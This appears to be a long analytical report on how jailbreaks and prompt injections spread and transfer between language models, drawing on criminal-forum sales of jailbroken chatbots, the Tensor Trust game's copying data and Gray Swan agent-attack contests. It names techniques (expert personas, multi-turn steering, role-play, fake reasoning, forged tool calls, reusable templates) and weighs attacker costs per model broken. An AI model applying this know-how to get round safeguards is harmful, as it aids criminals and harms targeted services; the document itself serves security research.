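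Google's 2026 reports describe something closer to the reuse of an idea. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers APT31, a Chinese state-backed group that gave Gemini the role of a cybersecurity expert in an invented scenario to get it to analyse weaknesses in particular American targets. In May 2026, Google reported that another group, UNC2814, had told the model to act as a senior security auditor, and that attackers often use expert personas this way. Each group fitted the persona to its own task, so developers had no fixed text to block.

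We can't tell from these cases whether the groups learned the approach from each other or from public posts. Posing as a security professional to ask for hacking advice is an obvious idea, so several groups could have thought of it separately. The reports also don't count how many jailbreaks were copied and how many were original, so we can't conclude from them that copying became less common between 2024 and 2026.

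Google can also collect public jailbreaks and search its logs for them, which it can't do with original ones. Copied jailbreaks therefore probably make up a larger share of the attempts Google detects than of all attempts.

Many people on criminal forums need help getting started. Sophos, a security company, describes a "knowledge gap" in which users ask each other about topics from basic setup to practical methods. Self-described experienced users post examples, and the discussions cover role-play, multi-stage prompting and gradual refinement. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, recalls that the prompts people copied in earlier years often didn't work. In the year to July 2026, she found users moving past fixed prompts and experimenting with ways to disguise requests and switch between models. Bitsight sells threat intelligence, so it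 has a commercial interest in finding that attackers are becoming more sophisticated, but the same change appears in Google's cases.

Jailbreaks can also spread through direct teaching. Boko Haram's training in jailbreaking passes from one cell to another, according to Cambridge research mentioned in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* A trainee can adapt when a model refuses, unlike someone who only receives the text of a jailbreak.

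### From a forum post to a product

The Russian-speaking seller Trim, whose hacking tool ran on jailbroken Claude models, gave away his methods before offering the tool. Mascellino reports that on 31 March 2026 Trim published a tutorial on a Russian-language forum with six named techniques, one of them a form of gradual multi-turn steering. He claimed a 90% success rate for another and recommended other models when Claude kept refusing. Another user replied with technical detail and confirmed that the methods worked. By 21 June, Trim had returned to the forum with a finished product.

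The product required less skill than the tutorial. Readers of the tutorial had to get access to Claude, apply the techniques and cope with refusals, while customers of the product entered a web address and, according to Trim, received a report on the site's weaknesses in under ten minutes. The tool combined Claude Opus 4.8 with the Chinese model GLM-5 and 14 ordinary scanning programs. Trim gave the first 50 testers free access, but Mascellino doesn't report how many people paid for it afterwards.

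Trim said he had bought access to Claude from a Telegram reseller for $4. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen credentials of this kind, whose victims are billed for the usage. A tool called MONST3R-AI is built to use them. The buyer enters stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets. Its seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight couldn't verify this, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026).

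Some sellers hide that they are reselling someone else's jailbroken model, so their customers use a jailbreak without knowing it. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers presented as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial models and open-source software. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that the sellers advertised it as purpose-built for attackers.

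Other services contain no jailbreak of a commercial model. Researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied WormGPT's leaked source code and found that it ran on Mistral-7B, a small model that is free to download. The operators had simply instructed it to pose as an AI without restrictions, as Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports. The advertised port scanning and self-modifying viruses didn't exist, and the service mostly repeated public articles about cybersecurity.

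Only about 200 of that service's more than 4,000 registered accounts, or roughly 5%, had paid. A separate breach of WormGPT earlier in 2026 exposed the data of about 19,000 users, according to Help Net Security, so the name may cover more than one service. Registered accounts are a poor guide to how many people use these tools, and even the number of paying customers doesn't show how many got anything useful.

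Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) gives typical prices of $20 to $50 a month for AI models sold on the darknet as hacking tools, and $200 to $350 for premium versions. Oleg Skulkin of the security company BI.ZONE told the newspaper that the main customers are beginners, who pay to avoid jailbreaking a model or running one on their own computers. Beginners are also the least able to judge what they have bought. Another analyst, Nikita Pryamukhin, said buyers of hacking tools are unlikely to ask the police to help them get a refund.

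Unlike a copied jailbreak text, a service that depends on a jailbroken commercial model can fail for every customer at once if the developer fixes the jailbreak or closes the seller's account. In August 2026, Sophos found a seller on a criminal forum marketing a chatbot called Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers suspect, with low confidence, that it runs on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen. Subscriptions were listed at $35 to $75 a month in the forum advertisement and $22 to about $47 on the service's own website. When Sophos asked the $22 version for simple malware, it produced source code, which the researchers didn't run. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) notes that such tools last longer because no vendor can patch them.

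Forum discussions suggest that skilled attackers are moving in the same direction. Bitsight counted mentions on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of jailbreaking grew by about three quarters, while mentions of AI overall grew by 45%. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek also rose sharply, while those of branded criminal chatbots such as WormGPT fell by 8.7%. These counts include complaints about failed jailbreaks as well as reports of successful ones. But Bitsight also found users ranking open models by how readily they comply, and some users removing the models' safeguards.

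Removing safeguards takes technical skill, but only one person has to do it. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that in 2026 Tech Against Terrorism found a self-described Nazi who had taken a model without its safeguards, given it a persona and sold it as a chatbot for $14.88. The chatbot answered questions about making explosives and biological toxins, and buyers didn't need to know any jailbreaks.

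## What do attackers copy when they can see each other's attacks?

Researchers can see from forum posts when a jailbreak appeared, but not who read it before using it. The records of Tensor Trust, an online game launched in 2023 by a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, come closer to showing this. Players use prompt injections to attack one another's instructions, and they don't need the model to produce anything dangerous. The records contain each attack's text, sender, recipient and result.

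### How the game works

A language model guards each player's account of virtual money. The player writes an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction, and the model is supposed to answer "access granted" only to someone who enters the code. An attacker picks another account, usually from a list of about ten with similar balances, and submits text without seeing the owner's instructions. The game puts this text between the two instructions and sends everything to the model. If the model's entire reply is "access granted", the attacker takes 10% of the owner's balance, or 5% if the owner wrote no closing instruction. Otherwise the owner earns a small reward.

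A hijack is an attack that makes the model grant access directly. Attackers can also trick the model into revealing the access code and then enter it themselves.

In the game *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024), the attack history is the most useful feature for studying copying. It shows owners every attack on their account, along with the model's reply, the result and any money lost. The front page also lists recent thefts, but only by account name and amount. The designers included the history so that players could repair their defences, and because they thought players would probably reuse successful attacks on other accounts. They expected each good strategy to spread until most active players had a defence against it.

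### Waves of strategies

In the first nine weeks, strategies came in waves. Most players began by ordering the model to grant access or reveal its instructions. Many then adopted a role-play that turned the guard into a "sentient door" with a new access code. Later they switched to a rare fragment of text that GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the game's only model, couldn't repeat correctly. The fragment often made the model disregard the owner's instructions. Players also started their attacks with long runs of one repeated character, which led the model to treat the owner's opening instruction as unrelated text.

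These trends are approximate. Toyer and colleagues used software to sort 3,912 successful attacks by their wording, then checked the groups by hand and settled on 16 strategies. The counts for the 16 strategies add up to 1,839, so more than half of the attacks weren't assigned to any. A strategy that many players tried without success wouldn't appear.

We also can't tell from the waves where players got their ideas. The rare fragment was already on a public list of odd strings, and somebody had shown on Twitter what repeated characters do. Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2023) announced the game in the post *Tensor Trust*, where they linked to sample attacks and invited players to a Discord server for tips. They had already seen players adapting well-known jailbreaks such as DAN. Players could also have changed strategy independently of each other, because owners had learned to block the old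 one.

The rules also limited copying. Strong players kept using the same attacks on beginners, so the designers first banned attacks on accounts more than one rank below the attacker's. This discouraged the best players from inventing interesting attacks, so the designers replaced it with restrictions on wording, such as a ban on vowels. Few copied texts would have met such a restriction, so players would presumably have copied more without it.

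### Separating copying from activity

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines whether players learned from the attacks they received, using all 563,349 attack records from 17 June 2023 to 17 February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. The rest were tests players ran on their own defences or in a practice area.

Counting how often players sent texts they had received would overstate how much they copied from their attack history. Active players both receive and send more attacks, so they will sometimes send a text they have received even if they never open their history. A popular text can also reach the same player through Discord and a friend as well as the history.

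Chen and colleagues therefore compared texts for the same player at the same moment. They started with the first time each player received a given text, and left out texts that the player had already used or that were under 40 characters. They also left out texts containing the player's own access code, since entering a stolen code isn't copying a technique. This left 245,829 cases.

For each case, the researchers drew up to five comparison texts from attacks that other players had sent in the preceding 24 hours to accounts with the same model and a similar balance. The player in each case hadn't used these texts before and didn't receive them in the following two weeks. The researchers then checked which of the texts the player sent to somebody else within a week.

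Suppose a player receives text A while texts B to F are circulating among similar accounts. If she then attacks a hundred people, she has a hundred chances to use any of the six, so her activity alone doesn't explain a preference for A. If she regularly picks up whatever is popular on Discord, she should sometimes use B to F as well. A strong preference for the received text across thousands of such cases is good evidence that receiving a text makes a player more likely to use it.

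### Players mostly copied what had beaten them

The results depended heavily on how the attack had affected the recipient. The counts of reused texts in the table are calculated from the rates.

| What happened | Texts | Reused within a week | Approximate number reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 13,839 | 10.0% | 1,380 |
| Attack failed but revealed the access code | 7,164 | 7.4% | 530 |
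| Near-miss | 9,621 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Attack failed | 215,205 | 0.72% | 1,550 |
| Comparison text, never received | 1,220,305 | 0.03% | 400 |

Of the times players reused a successful attack within two weeks of receiving it, 81% were within the first day.

Even so, players reused slightly more texts that had failed against them than texts that had succeeded, because they received about 16 times as many failures. Reusing a failed attack can make sense, since a player with a strong defence may expect it to work against a weaker one. The study also classified each text by its first arrival, so some texts counted as failures may have succeeded when another attacker sent them to the same player later.

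In a near-miss, the model replies "access granted" but adds something, such as an offer to help. The game counts this as a failure and pays the owner. A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study read 104 near-miss replies and judged that 69% granted access and another 29% partly did. Players still copied near-miss texts about as rarely as ordinary failures. In 58% of near-misses, the same attacker hijacked the account within an hour, nearly always with a different text. The recipients reused the later, successful text in 18% of those cases and the near-miss text in 1.4%.

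Attacks that revealed the access code followed the same pattern. Players reused 9.5% of them when the attacker then stole money within an hour, but only 3.0% when the attacker did not.

Players were more likely to reuse attacks that had beaten them, and this does not seem to be only because successful attacks are better texts. Chen and colleagues looked at texts that beat some players and failed against others, and adjusted for the defence that received the attack and the person who sent it. Players were still 7.3 percentage points more likely to reuse a text if it had beaten them (95% interval 6.2 to 8.5).

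The evidence that players copied received texts regardless of outcome is much weaker. Comparison texts were limited to those that did not reach the player for two weeks. This probably excluded some of the fastest-spreading texts and so made the received ones look more attractive. When Chen and colleagues dropped this condition and adjusted for each text's identity and popularity, the overall difference between received and comparison texts fell to 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference for successful attacks was still 8.3 points.

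### Is this payoff-biased copying?

In payoff-biased copying, people copy what they have seen succeed. Researchers usually contrast it with conformist copying, in which people favour whatever is common. If 60% of the attacks a player sees are role-play and she copies one at random, she will choose role-play 60% of the time, whereas a conformist would choose it more often. A payoff-biased copier would look at which attacks had worked, and might choose encoding if the role-play had failed.

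Copying what succeeds (payoff-biased learning) and copying what is common (conformity) are hard to tell apart in most records, because successful techniques tend to become common. Researchers have separated them outside AI. *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions* (2017) studied wild capuchin monkeys that were picking up new ways of processing food, and found strong evidence of payoff-biased learning and none of conformity.

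Chen and colleagues interpret their results as consistent with payoff-biased copying. Players were more likely to use a text if it had beaten them than if the same text had not, which supports this interpretation because the text's general popularity can't explain the difference. Recipients were also five to six percentage points less likely to reuse a text when roughly three times as many players were using it, after similar adjustments. Players couldn't see these totals, though, and may have avoided popular texts because they expected others to have blocked them.

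Besides giving the owner information, a successful attack takes the owner's money and locks the account for up to an hour, so the owner is more likely to look up what happened than after a failed attack. Some of the copying may therefore happen because the loss draws the owner's attention, and a player who had watched the same attack succeed against a stranger might have copied it less. The near-misses don't settle this because they cost the owner nothing, and the revealed access codes don't either, because a theft both hurts the owner and shows that the method works. Chen and colleagues suggest experiments that vary the loss and the information separately.

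Revenge seems to explain little of the difference in reuse between successful attacks and comparison texts, which were reused less. About a third of the cases of reuse included an attack on the original sender, but counting only reuse against third parties reduced the difference only from 8.8 to 8.0 points. Rivalry may matter more. Excluding pairs of players who had each attacked the other at least five times removed 29% of the cases and reduced the difference to 5.4 points.

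Chen and colleagues found that players used their attackers' other texts no more often than the comparison texts. If players were learning attacks by talking with their attackers, as friends or on a shared Discord server, they would probably have picked up some of those other texts too. A general connection between the two players is therefore unlikely to explain the copying, but an attacker could still have discussed one particularly good text with the victim.

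The case for payoff bias is also weaker beyond exact copies. The researchers grouped texts with similar wording into families, and checked whether players who had never used a family began to use a different text from it. Compared with after a failed attack, this was 2.6 points more likely after a successful one and 2.2 points more likely after a near-miss. Players didn't copy near-miss texts, but may have seen them as good ideas that needed changes. A player who cares only about results can reasonably do this, but it means that developers can't assume readers will learn nothing from an unsuccessful attack.

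### Active attackers did most of the copying

Players who were already attacking others did nearly all of the copying. Among players who had attacked nobody in the preceding week, the success of a text they had received made them only 0.4 percentage points more likely to reuse it. The increase was 4.5 points for players who had made one to nine attacks, 8.2 points for those with 10 to 49, and 17.4 points for those with 50 or more.

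Recipients were about equally likely to attack somebody in the following week whether the attack on them had succeeded or failed. In 61% of all cases, they attacked nobody. Recipients who did attack were 31 percentage points more likely to use the text they had received if it had just succeeded against them.

Experience mattered mostly because experienced players also tended to be active. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for a player's recent attacks, the number of earlier attacks had little further effect. Active players have more opportunities to use a new text, so the results don't show that they are better at learning from attacks.

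Hardly anyone began attacking by copying an attack they had received. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, 77 had received an attack before sending their first, and six used a received text for that first attack. In total, 4,415 accounts received attacks, so at least 1,171 received attacks and never sent any. Many of their owners had probably stopped playing. The game attracts people who already want to try attacking models, so it is a poor test of whether seeing an attack would lead someone without that interest to start attacking.

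### Second-hand texts succeeded more often

Chen and colleagues also worked backwards from 300,092 attacks to find out where the texts came from. After they again left out short texts and stolen access codes, the remaining attacks included 18,817 successful hijacks.

| Where the attacker's text came from | Share of attacks | Share of successful hijacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker had received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
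| Attacker had received a similar text | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Others had used it earlier, source unknown | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Attacker was the first to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |

Received texts succeeded four times as often as texts that the attacker was first to use. Players mostly copy drafts that worked, whereas someone who writes an original attack may go through dozens of failed drafts, each counted as an attempt with a new text. Texts that players had picked up from unknown sources did nearly as well as received texts, which suggests that this selection, rather than any improvement in players' skill, explains much of the advantage.

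The 23.2% counts texts that attackers had received before first using them, but some of those attackers may have learned the text elsewhere. It also excludes players who took an idea from their attack history and rewrote it completely. Toyer and colleagues describe players combining the best strategies from several attacks made on their accounts, which would often produce a text that looks new.

Some texts passed through several players. Chen and colleagues found 3,896 cases in which a player received a text before first using it. In 18% of these cases, the sender had also received the text from someone else, and the longest chain had seven successive recipients.

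Nearly half of successful hijacks still used texts that the attacker was the first to submit, so attackers kept inventing texts as well as copying them. Entrants also mix copying and invention in programming contests where they can borrow from each other. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) studied 14 years of such contests. Successful small changes to the current best entry outnumbered successful big departures from it by 16 to 1, and entries became less varied over time as people refined the best solutions.

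A second study of the contests, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020), found that most progress came from people who both copied and innovated, not from people who mainly did one or the other. Tensor Trust's active players may be similar, but nobody has sorted them this way. One difference is that a good program keeps working for the rest of a contest, while the owner of a Tensor Trust account can change the defence after each defeat.

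### Most returning owners changed their defences

Owners also used their attack histories to repair their defences. Chen and colleagues followed 12,531 breaches, each the first time a family of attacks hijacked a particular account. The owner returned to the game within a week in only 27% of cases. In 78% of those cases, the owner changed their defence that week, usually by rewriting the instructions. The owner tested the attack or a similar text on their own account in 42% of them, and sent one to another player in 45%. Because 78% and 45% add up to 123%, the owner must have both changed their defence and sent an attack in at least 23% of these cases.

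The 78% figure probably overstates how much breaches changed owners' behaviour, because players also adjusted their defences at other times. Across all breaches, including those whose owners stayed away, 17% were followed by a changed defence within a day. The rate after failed attacks on the same accounts differed by only 3.3 percentage points.

The repairs seemed to work. In 218 cases, attackers used the same family of texts on an account both before and after its owner changed the defence, and their success rate fell from 54% to 24%. The family might have been becoming less effective everywhere, so Chen and colleagues also checked other accounts over the same periods, where the rate fell only from 30% to 28%. Attackers' success rate therefore fell by about 28 points more on the repaired accounts than on the others.

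The study's main estimate of this difference is smaller, at 24.5 points (95% interval 13.3 to 36.2). It is a weighted average of 203 cases that had attacks on both the repaired account and other accounts in both periods. Five attack families carry 45% of the weight, but leaving out any one of them keeps the estimate between 22.1 and 29.5 points. Some of the difference may come from attackers choosing whether to come back and owners choosing when to make changes.

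Defences improved most against the exact text that had caused the breach. The relative fall in success was 47.4 points for that text alone, and 16.5 points under a looser definition of a family that included texts with less similar wording. These estimates come from different sets of cases, but they suggest that many owners were better at blocking the wording they had seen than the idea behind it. OpenAI's 2023 updates to ChatGPT had a similar weakness. Watkins and colleagues also saw players write defences against particular attacks, such as DAN.

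It is harder to show that reading an attack helped owners repair their defences. Chen and colleagues could study reuse by comparing texts that players had received with texts they hadn't, but they had no such comparison for repair because every owner could read the attacks. An owner who knew only that somebody had broken in might have rewritten the defence just as quickly, though perhaps less effectively. The best sign that owners used the text is that they tested attacks on their own accounts. But when an owner both tested an attack and changed the defence within the week, the test came first in only 24% of cases, so most of these owners apparently rewrote the defence first and then used the attack to check it.

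Chen and colleagues propose experiments in which some victims see the full attack, while others see a description of the technique or get the text only after making a repair. If a description were enough for most repairs, services could warn victims without giving them text to copy, though readers could still reuse the idea.

### How far the results apply outside the game

Copying was unusually easy and attractive in Tensor Trust because players earned money by attacking, the rules allowed it, and players could see in the history exactly which texts had worked. Readers of a criminal forum often have only the seller's word for a jailbreak's success rate. They may still favour jailbreaks that seem to work, but they will copy more that don't if they can't check the claims. People who risk losing an account or being prosecuted may also be slower to try something they have just seen.

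Tensor Trust's victims were also unusual because they were attackers themselves. A hospital employee who finds a prompt injection in an email has no obvious reason to send it to another hospital. The game's players are more like contest entrants, forum members and red-teamers who read each other's work.

The models in the game are old. Of the attacks on other players, 78% targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the rest targeted Claude Instant or Google's PaLM 2. Even in 2023, GPT-4 resisted 84.3% of a set of hijacks that Toyer and colleagues had chosen because they worked on those three weaker models, so the game's success rates have little bearing on current systems. Players' preference for attacks that have already worked may depend less on the model, but attackers may have fewer successes to copy if effective attacks are rarer on current models.

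Both studies also grouped attacks by wording. A research assistant confirmed that pairs of texts in the same family nearly always used the same technique. But when the assistant checked 30 pairs that fell just outside the study's definition of a family, 73% also used the same technique. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the copying of texts quite well, but missed some of the copying of ideas. The game's records also show only that an attack arrived, not whether the owner opened the entry and read it.

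## Does an attack found on one model pay off on others?

A Tensor Trust player who copied an attack could usually expect the next account to run the same model. People who attack commercial services face many different models, and an attack that works on one may fail on the rest. If it does transfer, the attacker can use a single discovery against several targets. Transfer therefore affects which techniques are worth looking for and where to look, because an attacker could search for attacks on an easy model and reuse the successful ones on harder models.

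### What transfer is worth

Suppose that finding a working attack takes 100 attempts, and that success is worth the same on each of five models. If a technique works only on the model where the attacker found it, the attacker makes 100 attempts per successful target. If a second technique also works on each of the other four models with probability 0.4, the expected number of successful targets is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6. Trying it once on each of those four models brings the total to 104 attempts, or 104/2.6 = 40 per successful target. The second technique could take up to 256 attempts to find before it required more attempts per successful target than the first.

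The result depends heavily on the probability of 0.4, which is invented. If it were 0.05, the attacker could expect to break only 1.2 targets, at about 87 attempts each, and transfer would hardly matter.

### Replaying attacks on other models

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes. In 44 scenarios, entrants tried to make an agent leak private data, adopt forbidden goals, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions, and they broke every model in every scenario. They could write to the agent directly or plant text in material that it read. The $171,800 in prizes partly rewarded the total number of successes, so entrants had a reason to reuse whatever worked.

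To measure transfer, the researchers replayed successful attacks on other models. They kept each conversation up to the first model's final response, deleted that response, and let the new model reply and use its tools until it stopped. An AI judge then decided whether the attack had worked. The replays cost roughly $1,000 in model fees, far less than the prizes for finding the attacks.

Replaying a long conversation on a new model can overstate transfer, because the new model sees earlier replies that another model wrote and may continue with something it would have refused to start. It can also understate transfer, because a replay can't adjust each message to the new model's replies, as a human attacker would.

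Attacks that had worked on more robust models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, transferred best. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were especially vulnerable to attacks found on other models. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

The researchers also tested 19 models against a collection of 4,700 successful attacks. Entrants had never attacked two of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. A single attack per scenario made the agents break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which are the fairer test because the collection includes attacks that had already succeeded against most of the 19 models.

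Most of the successful attacks were tailored to one scenario and one model, but some were templates that needed only a new task filled in. One template worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. On average, it would break about 2.2 of these five models per scenario, close to the 2.6 in the invented example. But this was one of the best templates in the contest, and the paper doesn't list Claude or GPT models among the models it broke.

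### Attacks on robust models transferred better

Gray Swan's 2026 competition, in which entrants attacked 13 newer models by planting text, shows the same asymmetry in more detail. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, on those 13 models and two others.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks rerun | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
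|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that had beaten Opus, the hardest model to break, worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen often worked on other weak models, but never on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that getting past strong safety training requires exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for weak models.

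The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference. Entrants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and these may be the scenarios where every model is easiest to break. The 276 attacks on Qwen must come from at least 31 scenarios, because no scenario supplied more than nine. This objection applies less to the 2025 result, because entrants in that contest broke every model in every scenario.

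Dziemian and colleagues also warn that transfer may look stronger than it is because entrants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. An entrant might develop a text on Gemini, improve it, and then break Opus with it. The records would list this as an attack on Opus, and its success on Gemini would count as transfer even though the entrant had developed it there. A measure of how much a persistent attacker can get out of one idea should include this kind of adaptation, but it makes 44–81% a poor estimate of the transfer rate for a text that nobody has tried on other models.

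Chance also affects whether an attack works. Attacks often failed when rerun on the same model they had originally worked on, so an attacker who gives up after one failure on a new model will discard some attacks that would have worked on a second try.

Across the whole collection, success rates ranged from 2.5% on Opus to 53% on Qwen. These averages mostly reflect attacks on weaker models, since 344 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus. The roughly 67 successes on Opus include at least 22 reruns of attacks that had already worked on it.

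Planting fake reasoning, the most successful strategy in the competition, transferred 27% of the time. Forged tool calls, formatting and earlier messages transferred slightly more often, around 30% of the time. The researchers think fake reasoning may lose some of its effect on other models because models lay out their reasoning differently.

A few templates transferred widely. The fake simulation that one entrant used in 21 scenarios also worked on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues found four other groups of near-identical attacks, each covering three to eight scenarios and five to nine models. The five groups contain only 117 attacks, but successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time entrants discovered such templates. Four of the five groups each came from a single person, so people who found a good template seem to have reused it across models themselves.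 The fifth came from nine people, who may have copied each other or already known the technique.

### Is it better to start with an easy model?

At the average rates in the 2026 figures, one success in the competition took about 12 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 200 on Claude Opus 4.5. If an attack that succeeded on Opus then had a 44% to 81% chance of working on each of the other 12 models, it would break about six to eleven models in total. Counting the attempts on Opus and one on each of the others, that is roughly 20 to 34 attempts per model broken, which is fewer than a direct attack on Sonnet takes but more than a direct attack on Gemini.

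So an attacker who can use any capable model does better to attack the easiest one, and hardly needs transfer. An attacker who needs a robust model is unlikely to break it by collecting attacks that work on weak ones. An attack on Opus probably takes more than 200 attempts in total, though, since entrants may have made many earlier attempts on other models while developing it.

A calculating attacker would start with a model known to be weak. The competition provides no evidence on whether real attackers do this, because entrants saw only false model names and couldn't identify such a model in advance.

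Studies outside the contests also find that transfer is common but unreliable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how well models resist jailbreaks, reports tests in which the most transferable method succeeded on a new model about 43% of the time on average. Some methods worked more often on the new model than on the model used to create the prompts. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reports that attacks transferred from open-weight models to commercial ones succeeded 21% of the time in preliminary tests. Commercial services also screen incoming text, so this rate reflects both the models and their filters.

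Transfer may now be less useful to attackers than it used to be. In October 2025, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* called it a major vulnerability because attackers had no method of generating universal jailbreaks directly on large commercial models. In 2026, Timm and colleagues did this with a random search cheap enough that an attacker with a modest budget could repeat it on each target. But the search used published mechanisms, so it still relied on ideas transferring between models, even if the exact texts did not have to.

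### Why the same attack works on different models

One explanation for this transfer is that models process text in similar ways and so have similar weaknesses. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, called an internal representation. The lists differ in length and arrangement from model to model, so the researchers compared which prompts each model represents as close together. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 nearest neighbours in each model. Their similarity score is the number of neighbour links that two models share, divided by the number that appear in either model. If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the score is 50/150, or 0.33.

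The researchers then gave each model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, which combined 33 techniques with 313 forbidden requests, and collected ten replies to each prompt. An AI judge rated every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. The researchers measured a prompt's strength on the first model by its average rating, and counted the prompt as successful on the second model if at least one reply was rated 0.5 or higher.

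For each pair of models, they calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than one that failed on the second. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

Strength predicted success well for all pairs of highly similar models. Among less similar pairs, it predicted well for some and poorly for others. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). However, the AUROC can be close to 1 even if only a few prompts work on the second model, as long as they were the strongest ones on the first.

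Models from one developer often share training data and safety training, which could make them both similar and vulnerable to the same attacks. To test whether similarity itself matters, the researchers trained three models to imitate models from other families, using those models' answers to harmless questions. In one case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. In all three pairs, attacks that were strong on the imitator then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated, both with the existing prompts and with newly created attacks.

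The experiment is good evidence that imitation increases transfer, at least for these three pairs, but weaker evidence that internal similarity causes the increase. Training also changes which attacks are strong on the imitator. If it made the imitator harder to jailbreak, only the more powerful attacks would still count as strong, and the contests suggest that those transfer better anyway. There are also limits to how much models share. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attacks through a model's ordinary input can transfer, but attacks that directly alter its internal representations do not.

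*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), a later version of the similarity study, reports that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transfer far more often than those that use a cipher. It suggests that natural-language attacks exploit what models have in common, while ciphers rely on the quirks of one model. An attacker with many targets would then have a reason to prefer personas. Someone attacking a single model behind classifiers would have less reason to, which may partly explain why ciphers were so common in the set of jailbreaks from experienced red-teamers.

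### When models fail together

In the example with five models, the attacker can expect 2.6 targets whether or not the models fail independently, because the expected total is the sum of each model's chance of failing. But the spread of outcomes can be very different. The table compares three cases in which each of the four other models has a 40% chance of failing: the four fail independently, they form two pairs that each share a defence, or all four share one defence.

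| Models broken in total | Independent | Two pairs | One shared defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 36% | 60% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 35% | 48% | 0% |
| 4 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3% | 16% | 40% |
| Average | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

(Percentages are rounded.)

An attacker who needs only one more model, perhaps as a backup, does better if failures are independent. The chance of breaking at least one of the other four is then 87%, compared with 40% under a shared defence. The chance of breaking all five is 40% under a shared defence, 16% with two pairs and 3% if failures are independent. A shared defence also saves attempts, since the result on one of the four models reveals the result on the other three.

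The same jailbreak can work on several models because they use the same filter, come from the same developer, or share a pretraining run, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of sharing a pretraining run, using 150 small models. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of training data, then made two versions of each resulting model by giving it the same safety training in different orders. For each version, they recorded how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts avoided a refusal.

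Results for two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for runs on different data. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model starts from that model's pretraining run, so the product may share many of the model's weaknesses. The correlation between the two would probably be lower than 0.984, because companies change more than the order of the later training.

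Prompts that worked well on one model usually worked well on another, even when the models came from different runs. The top tenth of prompts on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another run with the same data. But the best of 91 attack templates stayed the best in only 27% of these model pairs, compared with 67% when the models shared a run. A change in the top template needn't matter if several are nearly tied, but sometimes a different template was clearly better on the new model. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first model, the order reversed on the second about a quarter of the time.

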